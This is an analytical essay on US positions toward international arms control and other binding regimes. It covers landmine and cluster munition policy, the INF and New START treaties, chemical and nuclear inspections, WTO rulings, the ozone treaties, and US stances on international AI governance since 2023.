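The United States wanted to keep using antipersonnel mines in Korea. Its proposed exception covered members supporting a UN command that had concluded an armistice, which described the American-led force in South Korea without naming the country. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), Clinton said that about 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that they needed mines to slow an attack until reinforcements arrived, and added that the minefields were clearly marked and no civilians lived there.

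American negotiators also wanted to protect weapons that scatter antitank mines together with antipersonnel mines, which stop soldiers from clearing the antitank mines by hand. The draft treaty allowed "anti-handling devices" attached to an antitank mine, and the United States proposed allowing them "near" the mine too. One negotiator told Velin the proposal was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* explains that the change would have saved three American systems.

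Clinton complained that the treaty permitted other countries' antitank weapons but banned America's. He had a point, since the other countries' attached devices and America's separate antipersonnel mines both protect antitank mines from tampering. But an attached device is meant to explode when someone disturbs the antitank mine, while a separate antipersonnel mine can kill anyone who walks past. Clinton answered that American mines destroyed themselves after a short time and that, as far as he knew, they had never harmed a civilian.

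The delegation also sought a right to withdraw if attacked and a delay in applying parts of the treaty. It eventually dropped the exception for Korea and asked instead for nine years in which it could, among other things, keep mines there. Canada's prime minister called Clinton to suggest dropping every demand except a long delay, but the other participants rejected the revised proposals too. The United States withdrew from the talks, and Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign. Eighty-nine countries adopted the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*.

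Other governments refused for several reasons. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to block a two-thirds majority, and some of them, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries. An exception for one country would have been hard to deny to others, since one government had already asked for the right to use mines when its national security was at stake. Delegates also told Velin that weakening the treaty for the United States was pointless because China and Russia would still not join. On withdrawal, some delegations argued that members would most need the ban in wartime. The final text therefore lets a state leave after six months' notice, but not while it is at war.

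Axworthy said the governments that wanted a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. In 1994, by contrast, negotiators had rewritten the seabed rules to bring the United States in. The United States stayed out of both treaties, but the landmine treaty's members kept the rule they wanted. Concessions at Oslo would not have guaranteed the Senate's consent either.

### Policy from Clinton to Trump

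Since then presidents have changed American policy repeatedly without a vote in Congress.

| Date | President | Antipersonnel mines that US forces could use | Plan to join the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Self-destructing mines outside Korea until 2003; long-lasting mines only in Korea | By 2006, if alternatives were ready |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Self-destructing mines anywhere; long-lasting mines only in Korea, until the end of 2010 | Abandoned |
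| 2014 | Obama | Only in Korea | Eventually |
| 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines anywhere | None |
| 2022 | Biden | Only in Korea | Eventually |
| 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines anywhere | None |

Clinton's deadlines passed without suitable alternatives, but the United States kept Bush's promise. According to Landmine Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by campaigners for the ban, the country reported that from 1 January 2011 it no longer used long-lasting mines of any kind, including anti-vehicle mines. The White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022) openly modeled Biden's limits outside Korea on the Ottawa treaty.

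The Korean argument has weakened since 1997. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* points out that the mines in the demilitarized zone now belong to South Korea, and argues that they no longer prevent the United States from joining. This goes a little too far, because the treaty also forbids members to help anyone use mines, and American officers have long planned to command South Korean troops in a war. The two countries would have to change those plans or keep Americans out of decisions about mines.

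### Mines for Ukraine

In November and December 2024 Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Russia was increasingly sending soldiers on foot ahead of its armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed to slow them. Officials said the mines would become inactive within weeks and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. The transfer ended a 32-year pause in American exports of such mines, according to FCNL (2021, since updated), a Quaker lobbying group.

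The United States had never promised other countries that it would not export such mines, but Ukraine had joined the Ottawa treaty, which forbids members to acquire them. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other members replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. He could not establish whether Trump had continued the transfers.

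### The 2025 reversal and the reports from Iran

On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, replaced Biden's limits with interim rules. His memorandum for the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Defense Department, lets regional commanders approve the use of self-destructing mines anywhere in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They must then tell Hegseth as soon as practicable. The military may destroy only mines that are unsafe or do not work.

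Hegseth kept the ban on American forces using long-lasting mines in combat. Every mine must still be designed to destroy itself within thirty days and have a backup that deactivates it. He also said the military would continue to follow the 1996 protocol, which the United States joined in 1999. He ordered a permanent policy within ninety days. A month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what the policy was.

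Human Rights Watch wrote its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) because of reports that American aircraft had dropped mines in Iran in March 2026. The letter cites images of American BLU-91/B antivehicle mines near villages. Iranian media reported deaths. In *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* (2026), The War Zone could not verify the images or the casualties, but thought using such mines near an underground missile base would make military sense.

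The images show BLU-91/B antivehicle mines, which the Ottawa treaty does not ban, so they alone do not show that the United States used a prohibited weapon. But the Gator system that delivers these mines is designed to scatter antipersonnel mines as well, and is one of the mixed systems that American negotiators tried to protect at Oslo. If the aircraft dropped both types, this was the first substantial American use of antipersonnel mines since 1991.

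### The cluster munitions convention

Norway and other governments repeated the Ottawa method for cluster munitions after consensus talks failed to produce a ban. They adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008. The United States did not attend but pressed its allies to protect joint military operations. Otherwise, officers from NATO members that joined the convention might have faced prosecution for working with American forces that used the weapons.

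US allies obtained Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which allows members and their soldiers to take part in operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. Members must also encourage non-members to join the convention and make their best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons.

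A British officer can therefore serve in a coalition headquarters while American aircraft drop cluster bombs, but may not drop them himself. Supporters of the clause thought several NATO countries would have stayed out of the treaty without it. Critics feared it would let members help with conduct they had renounced. Governments disagree about whether it also allows non-members, such as the United States, to store cluster munitions in a member's territory or transport them through it. Campaigners reported in 2024 that American forces had sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from a depot in Germany, which is a member.

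In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, Defense Secretary Robert Gates set a separate American standard. After 2018, US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Congress had already applied the same limit to exports. Gates argued that cluster munitions were legitimate weapons against targets spread over a wide area, and that without them commanders might need larger quantities of ordinary explosives.

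The Pentagon did not develop enough replacements in time. On 30 November 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped the deadline and let commanders approve the use of older munitions until replacements were available. He required new purchases to meet the 1 per cent limit or have other safeguards, such as self-destruct mechanisms.

In July 2023 Biden agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets, because its allies were running short of ordinary shells. The Pentagon put the bomblets' failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent. Each shell holds 72 or 88 bomblets, so even at that rate about two per shell would fail to explode on average. Biden used a legal waiver to bypass the limit on failure rates for exports. By October 2024 his administration had announced at least seven transfers.

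The defence of this decision was reasonable. Russia was already using cluster munitions that American officials believed failed far more often, and Ukraine wanted the shells to defend its own territory and promised to record where it fired them. Neither country had joined the convention, so accepting the shells did not break a treaty for Ukraine, whereas accepting the mines did. But the United States set aside its own limit as soon as an important partner needed weapons that exceeded it.

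### Restraint without membership

American conduct on landmines nevertheless changed greatly. The United States exported more than 5.6 million antipersonnel mines to thirty-eight countries between 1969 and 1992, according to Human Rights Watch's *United States and Antipersonnel Mines 2001* (2001). It then exported none for combat until 2024, and Landmine Monitor reports no production since 1997. Its stockpile held more than 11 million mines in 2001 and, according to Just Security, just over 3 million in 2014. American forces scattered nearly 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, about 28,000 of them antipersonnel, according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors. Their only confirmed use of antipersonnel mines since then was a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also became the largest funder of mine clearance.

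The record on cluster munitions is similar to the one on landmines, but shorter. American forces used them heavily in Iraq in 2003, but researchers have identified only one likely American attack with them in the two decades since, in Yemen in 2009. In 2016, soon after the Obama administration suspended deliveries of the weapons to Saudi Arabia, the last American manufacturer, Textron, decided to stop making them.

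The treaties are not the only reason for American restraint. Congress suspended exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, and Clinton restricted long-lasting mines in 1996, before anyone had drafted the Ottawa treaty. The campaign that produced the treaty also influenced Washington directly, especially through Senator Patrick Leahy. The mines may also have had limited military value. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon could not show that the mines it scattered in the Gulf War had caused any Iraqi casualties or damaged any equipment.

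The best evidence of the treaty's own influence is that Obama and Biden adopted most of its rules by name and said they hoped to join. Other non-members also became more restrained. In 2014 China told campaigners that it held five million antipersonnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2016). The campaign had previously put the total at 110 million, but that was an outside estimate, so the comparison probably overstates the reduction.

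American restraint held up best when it had few military drawbacks. The United States mostly fought weaker enemies on the offensive, when defensive minefields were seldom useful, and it made exceptions once Ukraine faced a large invading army. A policy is also easier to abandon than a treaty. Hegseth's interim rules took effect immediately, whereas a member of the Ottawa treaty must give six months' notice before withdrawing and explain its reasons to the UN Security Council.

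### Was the refusal prudent?

Five European members have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026, and Poland on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention.

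Defenders of American policy can fairly argue that these governments reached Clinton's conclusion once they faced a danger like the one in Korea. Ukraine's experience supports Clinton's position even more directly. Ukraine gave up antipersonnel mines in peacetime, and after Russia invaded, the treaty barred it from withdrawing. The United States had asked at Oslo for a right to withdraw in that situation.

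But the withdrawals are a better argument for keeping mines along a threatened border than for American policy as a whole. The United States has no such border, and its current rules apply worldwide. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains a member. The departing states had accepted the ban for years and gave notice before leaving.

The treaty also achieved a great deal without American membership. It still has 162 members, and Global Rift cites Landmine Monitor's count of more than 55 million mines destroyed. According to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high, and about 84 per cent of them were civilians. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for about half of these casualties.

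## Binding limits and inspections the United States accepted

The United States has accepted binding limits on some of its most important weapons and let foreign inspectors check compliance on American soil. The clearest cases are two nuclear treaties with Moscow, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010. Both applied the same rules to each side, so neither is an example of exemptionalism.

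### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes, so the United States kept other ways to strike the same targets. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

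To make cheating difficult, the treaty let each side send inspectors onto the other's territory for several kinds of checks. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reproduces the rules. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and support sites and updated the list every six months. Inspectors checked the first lists within ninety days after the treaty took effect, and later watched the other side destroy its missiles. They could also visit listed sites, including closed ones, at short notice. Each side could make twenty of these visits a year for three years, then fifteen a year for five years and ten a year for another five.

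The most unusual measure was permanent monitoring at one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore weighed, measured and scanned large railcars leaving the plant. Eight times a year, they could also have a missile's canister opened.

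The United States made no comparable missile. For reciprocity, it let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The first 21 Soviet inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day 24 Americans reached Votkinsk. Each side could station up to 30 people at the other's plant around the clock. They could patrol the perimeter and check large vehicles at the gates, but could not enter the plant.

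By May 1991 American inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet inspectors more than 230, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) quoted a description of the system as one of "unparalleled intrusiveness". Ronald Reagan's administration had originally wanted to go further and let inspectors visit suspicious sites anywhere. It dropped the demand in August 1987, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it, because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in American intelligence facilities and defence plants.

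Either government could raise a complaint in a joint commission, but no court or international body judged breaches. If the two governments disagreed, each had to decide for itself how to respond. Either could also withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

The right to inspect expired in 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Donald Trump's administration gave notice on 2 February 2019 and withdrew from the treaty six months later, with the support of its NATO allies. The U.S. Department of Defense (2019) blamed "sustained and repeated violations" by Russia. Trump had also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles.

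The withdrawal followed the treaty's procedure, and the Russian breach was a serious reason for it. But withdrawing also freed the United States to build missiles it wanted for use against China. In February 2026 an American official said new missiles in the formerly banned range were close to deployment.

### New START

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), and it took effect the following February. Each country could have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not. Both met these limits by the deadline of February 2018.

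The United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, which inspectors could check. They also shared technical data from up to five missile test flights a year, as NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains.

Under New START, each country could carry out eighteen inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020.

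The limits somewhat reduced American nuclear capability. The US Navy sealed four of the twenty-four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, and the Air Force converted dozens of B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russian officials doubted that the changes were permanent, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. They had some reason to, since in February 2026 the Air Force said it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it.

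New START inspections never resumed after the pandemic. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded in June by stopping its own notifications, The Washington Times (2023) reported. For its last three years, the treaty therefore limited the two arsenals with almost none of the verification that had made it credible.

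### The end of New START

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START in 2021 for five years, the most it allowed. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally keep its main limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally answered (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press (2026).

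The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, defended the decision in Geneva. His speech appears in the *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He acknowledged that the inspections and data exchanges had been useful, but argued that the treaty covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons and only a fraction of Russia's. It left out thousands of Russian short-range weapons, as well as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo that Russia had since tested. It also did not cover China, which DiNanno expected to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

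NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that the United States would have had to "bind itself unilaterally". He overlooks Putin's offer, which would have bound both sides politically. The better American objection is that neither side could have inspected the other's warheads to check compliance.

Letting the treaty expire did not close the gaps that DiNanno had correctly identified. China refused to join negotiations until the United States and Russia had made deep cuts. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators that Russia might add warheads to its missiles faster if the two countries began to compete. In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (Gottemoeller, 2026), she welcomed Trump's plan for a better treaty but argued for accepting the Russian offer.

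The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could also increase the warheads deployed on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, although this would take considerable time and money. In theory, it could add another 800 to 900 warheads to its submarines more quickly.

Some restraint has so far continued without a treaty. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said in February that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. In November the United States, Russia and China each still had fewer than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026), which proposed that all three promise to stay below that number. Countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite, so the promise would not need inspections, but it would not limit warheads.

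Formal negotiations have been slower. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps to limit their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

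### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons for all members and subjects them to inspection by an international organization in The Hague. The Senate approved the convention 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. The American chemical industry supported it, partly because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out.

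The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed all of them while international inspectors monitored the work. The destruction cost around $40 billion and ended at an army depot in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The United States missed the original deadline of 2007 and an extended one of 2012, mainly because of safety concerns and local opposition to burning the chemicals. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, before the convention existed, so the treaty mainly made an existing decision binding and open to inspection.

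Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse, though it may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movements to protect secrets. Yet the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security.

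The same law bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Its supporters wanted to protect military and commercial secrets. But the convention provides for outside analysis of samples so that the result does not depend on the inspected country's laboratories. If Iran or Russia passed a similar law, the United States would have little ground to complain.

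No president is known to have refused an inspection under this law, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The carve-out has therefore mattered mainly as an example to other countries. It also conflicts with the convention more clearly than the American conditions on human rights treaties conflict with those treaties. Those conditions changed what the United States had agreed to. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so the president's power to refuse exists only in American law, and using it against a challenge inspection would put the country in breach.

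In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspections there might have weakened the case for war. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, but an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

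### Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly building them. The United States does not have to accept these inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state. But West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to open American facilities too, except those with direct national security significance. An agreement on those terms took effect in 1980.

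After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. It requires countries to report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. The American version, which took effect in 2009, contains the model's provisions but excludes any activity with "direct national security significance to the United States", along with related places and information. The American government decides what the exclusion covers.

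A country without nuclear weapons has no such exclusion. It can arrange an inspection to protect sensitive information, but it cannot declare a whole activity off limits. The American text is therefore a clear exception. It is much more defensible than the law on chemical inspections, because the agency agreed to it openly and the United States could lawfully have refused inspections altogether. Since the United States already has nuclear weapons, inspections there serve mainly to share the burden and encourage other countries to accept them. The agency has inspected few American sites and used its limited budget elsewhere.

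### Refusals and withdrawals

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and had led the negotiations. Opponents argued that small underground explosions might escape detection and that the country might one day need to test to be sure its weapons worked. In his February 2026 speech, DiNanno alleged that China had muffled a nuclear test in June 2020 to hide it from seismic monitors. If true, this supports the opponents' concern about detection. But the treaty would allow on-site inspections of suspicious events, which cannot begin until the United States and several other countries, including China, ratify it.

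The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the United States joined in 1975, has no inspection system. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, and that their visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets.

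This technical objection was reasonable, because a hidden biological weapons programme needs much less space than a missile factory and can look like ordinary research. But some American secrecy was harder to justify. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed biodefence projects, including the construction of a model germ bomb, that the government had not declared under the convention's existing voluntary reporting system. That December the United States went further than rejecting one draft and tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

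The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither superpower could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. In 1985 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department lawyer who also defended leaving the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, argued for the Reagan administration that the treaty allowed testing of space-based defences using new technology. Many senators objected that the Senate had not approved this interpretation in 1972. When the Senate consented to the INF Treaty in 1988, it required the president to follow the interpretation that the two branches shared at the time of consent.

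Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it withdrew the following June. He wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea and did not accuse Russia of a breach. Thirty-two members of Congress sued to stop him, but a judge dismissed the case.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory, including that of the United States. Trump withdrew the United States in November 2020, saying that Russia was restricting flights near Kaliningrad and Georgia. European allies shared the complaint but wanted to keep the treaty, which gave countries without advanced satellites their own images of Russian forces.

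### Trade rulings

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best evidence that the United States can accept an outside court. When one member accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel of trade experts decides the case. Either side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven people. The ruling became binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so the United States had no veto. If the loser did not comply, the winner could get permission to impose trade sanctions of equivalent value.

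Congress accepted the WTO's dispute settlement system in 1994 through ordinary legislation, which passed the Senate by 76 votes to 24. The law protects American sovereignty by preventing WTO rulings from changing federal law and private parties from enforcing them in court. But Congress and presidents have often changed the law themselves in response to rulings. The United States has brought more than 120 complaints and faced more than 150.

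American governments complied with trade rulings in several expensive and politically sensitive cases. Bush lifted his steel tariffs in December 2003 after losing an appeal, when the European Union was about to impose sanctions on $2.2 billion of American goods. Congress repealed a tax break for exporters in 2004, after European sanctions had begun. In December 2015 it repealed a law requiring country-of-origin labels on beef and pork, less than two weeks after arbitrators set the sanctions Canada and Mexico could impose at about $1 billion a year.

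In other cases the United States paid or simply did not comply. It kept cotton subsidies that the WTO had ruled against and paid Brazil hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid sanctions. In 2005 Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, but the WTO allowed it sanctions of only $21 million a year. Antigua had the same legal rights as the European Union but could do little economic damage, and more than a decade later the United States had neither opened its market nor reached a settlement.

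American officials of both parties came to believe that the Appellate Body was exceeding its authority. They complained that it missed its ninety-day deadline, treated earlier rulings as precedents and created obligations that members had never accepted. They particularly disliked its decisions against American methods of calculating anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Barack Obama's administration blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016. Donald Trump's administration then blocked all appointments, and from 11 December 2019 the body lacked the three members it needed to hear a new appeal.

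Some of the complaints were fair, and in 2019 other governments proposed changes that addressed many of them. The United States rejected the proposals as insufficient, and Biden also refused to allow appointments. Members can still bring cases, but a country that loses can now prevent a final ruling by appealing, because the appeals body cannot hear the case.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The Biden administration replied that the WTO had no authority to judge a member's security needs, a claim similar to the one the Connally reservation had made about domestic matters. It then appealed, although the United States had blocked the WTO's appeals body from hearing cases. The blockage also affected disputes between other countries, and some members, including the European Union and China,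 have set up a temporary arbitration system for appeals among themselves.

### The ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Reagan supported it, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. The government's analysis found that preventing skin cancer would be worth far more than the cost of replacing the chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

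The Montreal Protocol also allows a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers if consensus fails, and the new limits bind members that voted against them. The majority must include most of the developed countries and most of the developing countries that vote. In practice members have agreed by consensus, but the United States accepted a voting rule of a kind that American governments have opposed elsewhere. Reagan refused to accept a similar risk from the seabed treaty's review conference.

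In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but strongly warm the climate. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. Congress had already ordered similar cuts in a 2020 law that Trump signed, and American manufacturers wanted to sell the replacements abroad. So even a divided Senate could approve a multilateral environmental treaty when industry supported it and American law already required most of the same measures.

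### What the accepted limits had in common

The table compares these cases on five features that might explain why the United States accepted them.

| Case | Capable rival | Reciprocity | Verifiability | Who judges breaches | Cost to domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Soviet Union, then Russia | Equal limits and inspection rights | High until inspections ended in 2001 | Each government, after talks in a joint commission | Low; sea and air missiles remained legal |
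| New START | Russia | Equal limits and inspection rights | High until inspections stopped in 2020 | Each government, after talks in a joint commission | Modest and largely reversible |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Russia, with a larger stockpile | Equal under the treaty, weakened by American law | High at declared sites, lower elsewhere | Member governments, using inspectors' findings | High for the budget, low for industry |
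| Additional Protocol | None required | Unequal; the United States has a security exclusion | Limited by the exclusion | The IAEA's board of governments | Low |
| World Trade Organization | European Union and other large markets | Equal legal rights, unequal power to retaliate | High; tariffs and laws are mostly public | Independent panels and, until 2019, an appeals body | High for protected industries |
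| Montreal Protocol and Kigali Amendment | None in the military sense; other producers competed | Shared limits, with more time for developing countries | Fairly high; there were few producers | Member governments | Low once substitutes existed |

Reciprocity was the most common feature of these agreements, since only the Additional Protocol openly gave the United States better terms than most other members. In the two nuclear treaties, the United States accepted limits in return for fewer Soviet or Russian missiles and a right to inspect those that remained, which it could not easily have gotten otherwise. Joining a court that might try American soldiers would bring no comparable concession from a rival.

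A capable rival seems to have been essential only for limits on major weapons. The United States accepted the ozone treaties without one because they brought health benefits and business opportunities. In trade, though, the different treatment of Europe and Antigua suggests that its trading partner's ability to retaliate helped determine whether the United States complied with a ruling.

Verifiability helps explain why the United States accepted inspections of missile plants but rejected inspections of biological laboratories. Cost also matters, as chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties, while drug companies were wary of the biological weapons protocol. But in the steel and export tax cases, American governments overruled powerful domestic interests when the alternative was foreign sanctions.

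The arms control treaties left governments to make the final decision about breaches, so an American president never had to obey a foreign judge on national defence. At the WTO, by contrast, independent judges ruled against the United States for more than two decades, and Washington usually complied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it always rejects outside courts. Yet the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body while still one of the system's main users.

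These features did not guarantee acceptance. The test ban applied equally to Russia and China, had a worldwide monitoring network and would have preserved an American lead in nuclear weapons knowledge, but the Senate rejected it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was reciprocal, was easy to monitor by satellite and involved no outside judges. The United States left it after thirty years, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and American leaders wanted the defences the treaty prohibited.

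## American positions on international AI rules since 2023

No treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) binds the United States, and neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump has sought one that would limit American military or intelligence work. Biden's diplomats promoted voluntary standards and signed a treaty that largely leaves out national security. Trump's diplomats have opposed most UN initiatives on AI, even voluntary ones, but have agreed to discuss AI incidents directly with China.

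### Voluntary standards under Biden

In February 2023 the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration has no legal force, and nobody checks compliance. Nearly sixty countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

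The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy required little change at the Pentagon, because it mostly invited other countries to adopt practices that American policy already mandated. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither the directive nor the declaration bans weapons that select and attack targets without further human approval. The first version of the declaration also stated that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment the United States, Britain and France had already made in 2022. The version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted this statement.

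Biden's diplomats were more ambitious about civilian AI. In November 2023 the United States, China and other governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm and called for cooperation to prevent it. The United States then led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024. The resolution urged governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it was not binding and covered only AI "in the non-military domain".

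Trump's first administration had also supported this kind of voluntary cooperation. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in 2019 the United States endorsed AI principles drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A year later it helped found the Global Partnership on AI.

### The Council of Europe convention

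The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding AI agreement that the United States has signed. The United States does not belong to the Council, a human rights organisation with forty-six members, but it took part in the negotiations as an observer and signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. Parties must ensure that AI systems used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people a way to challenge violations.

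American negotiators wanted the Council of Europe's AI convention to cover only public authorities unless a country chose to go further. The European Commission wanted it to cover private companies too. Under the compromise in Article 3, every party must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". An American government could therefore try to satisfy the convention with existing consumer and civil rights laws.

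The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with other international law. Every party can use these exemptions, so the United States got no special treatment, unlike in the Security Council resolutions that exempted its personnel from the International Criminal Court. European governments also wanted the exemptions, and the European Union's AI Act excludes military and national security uses.

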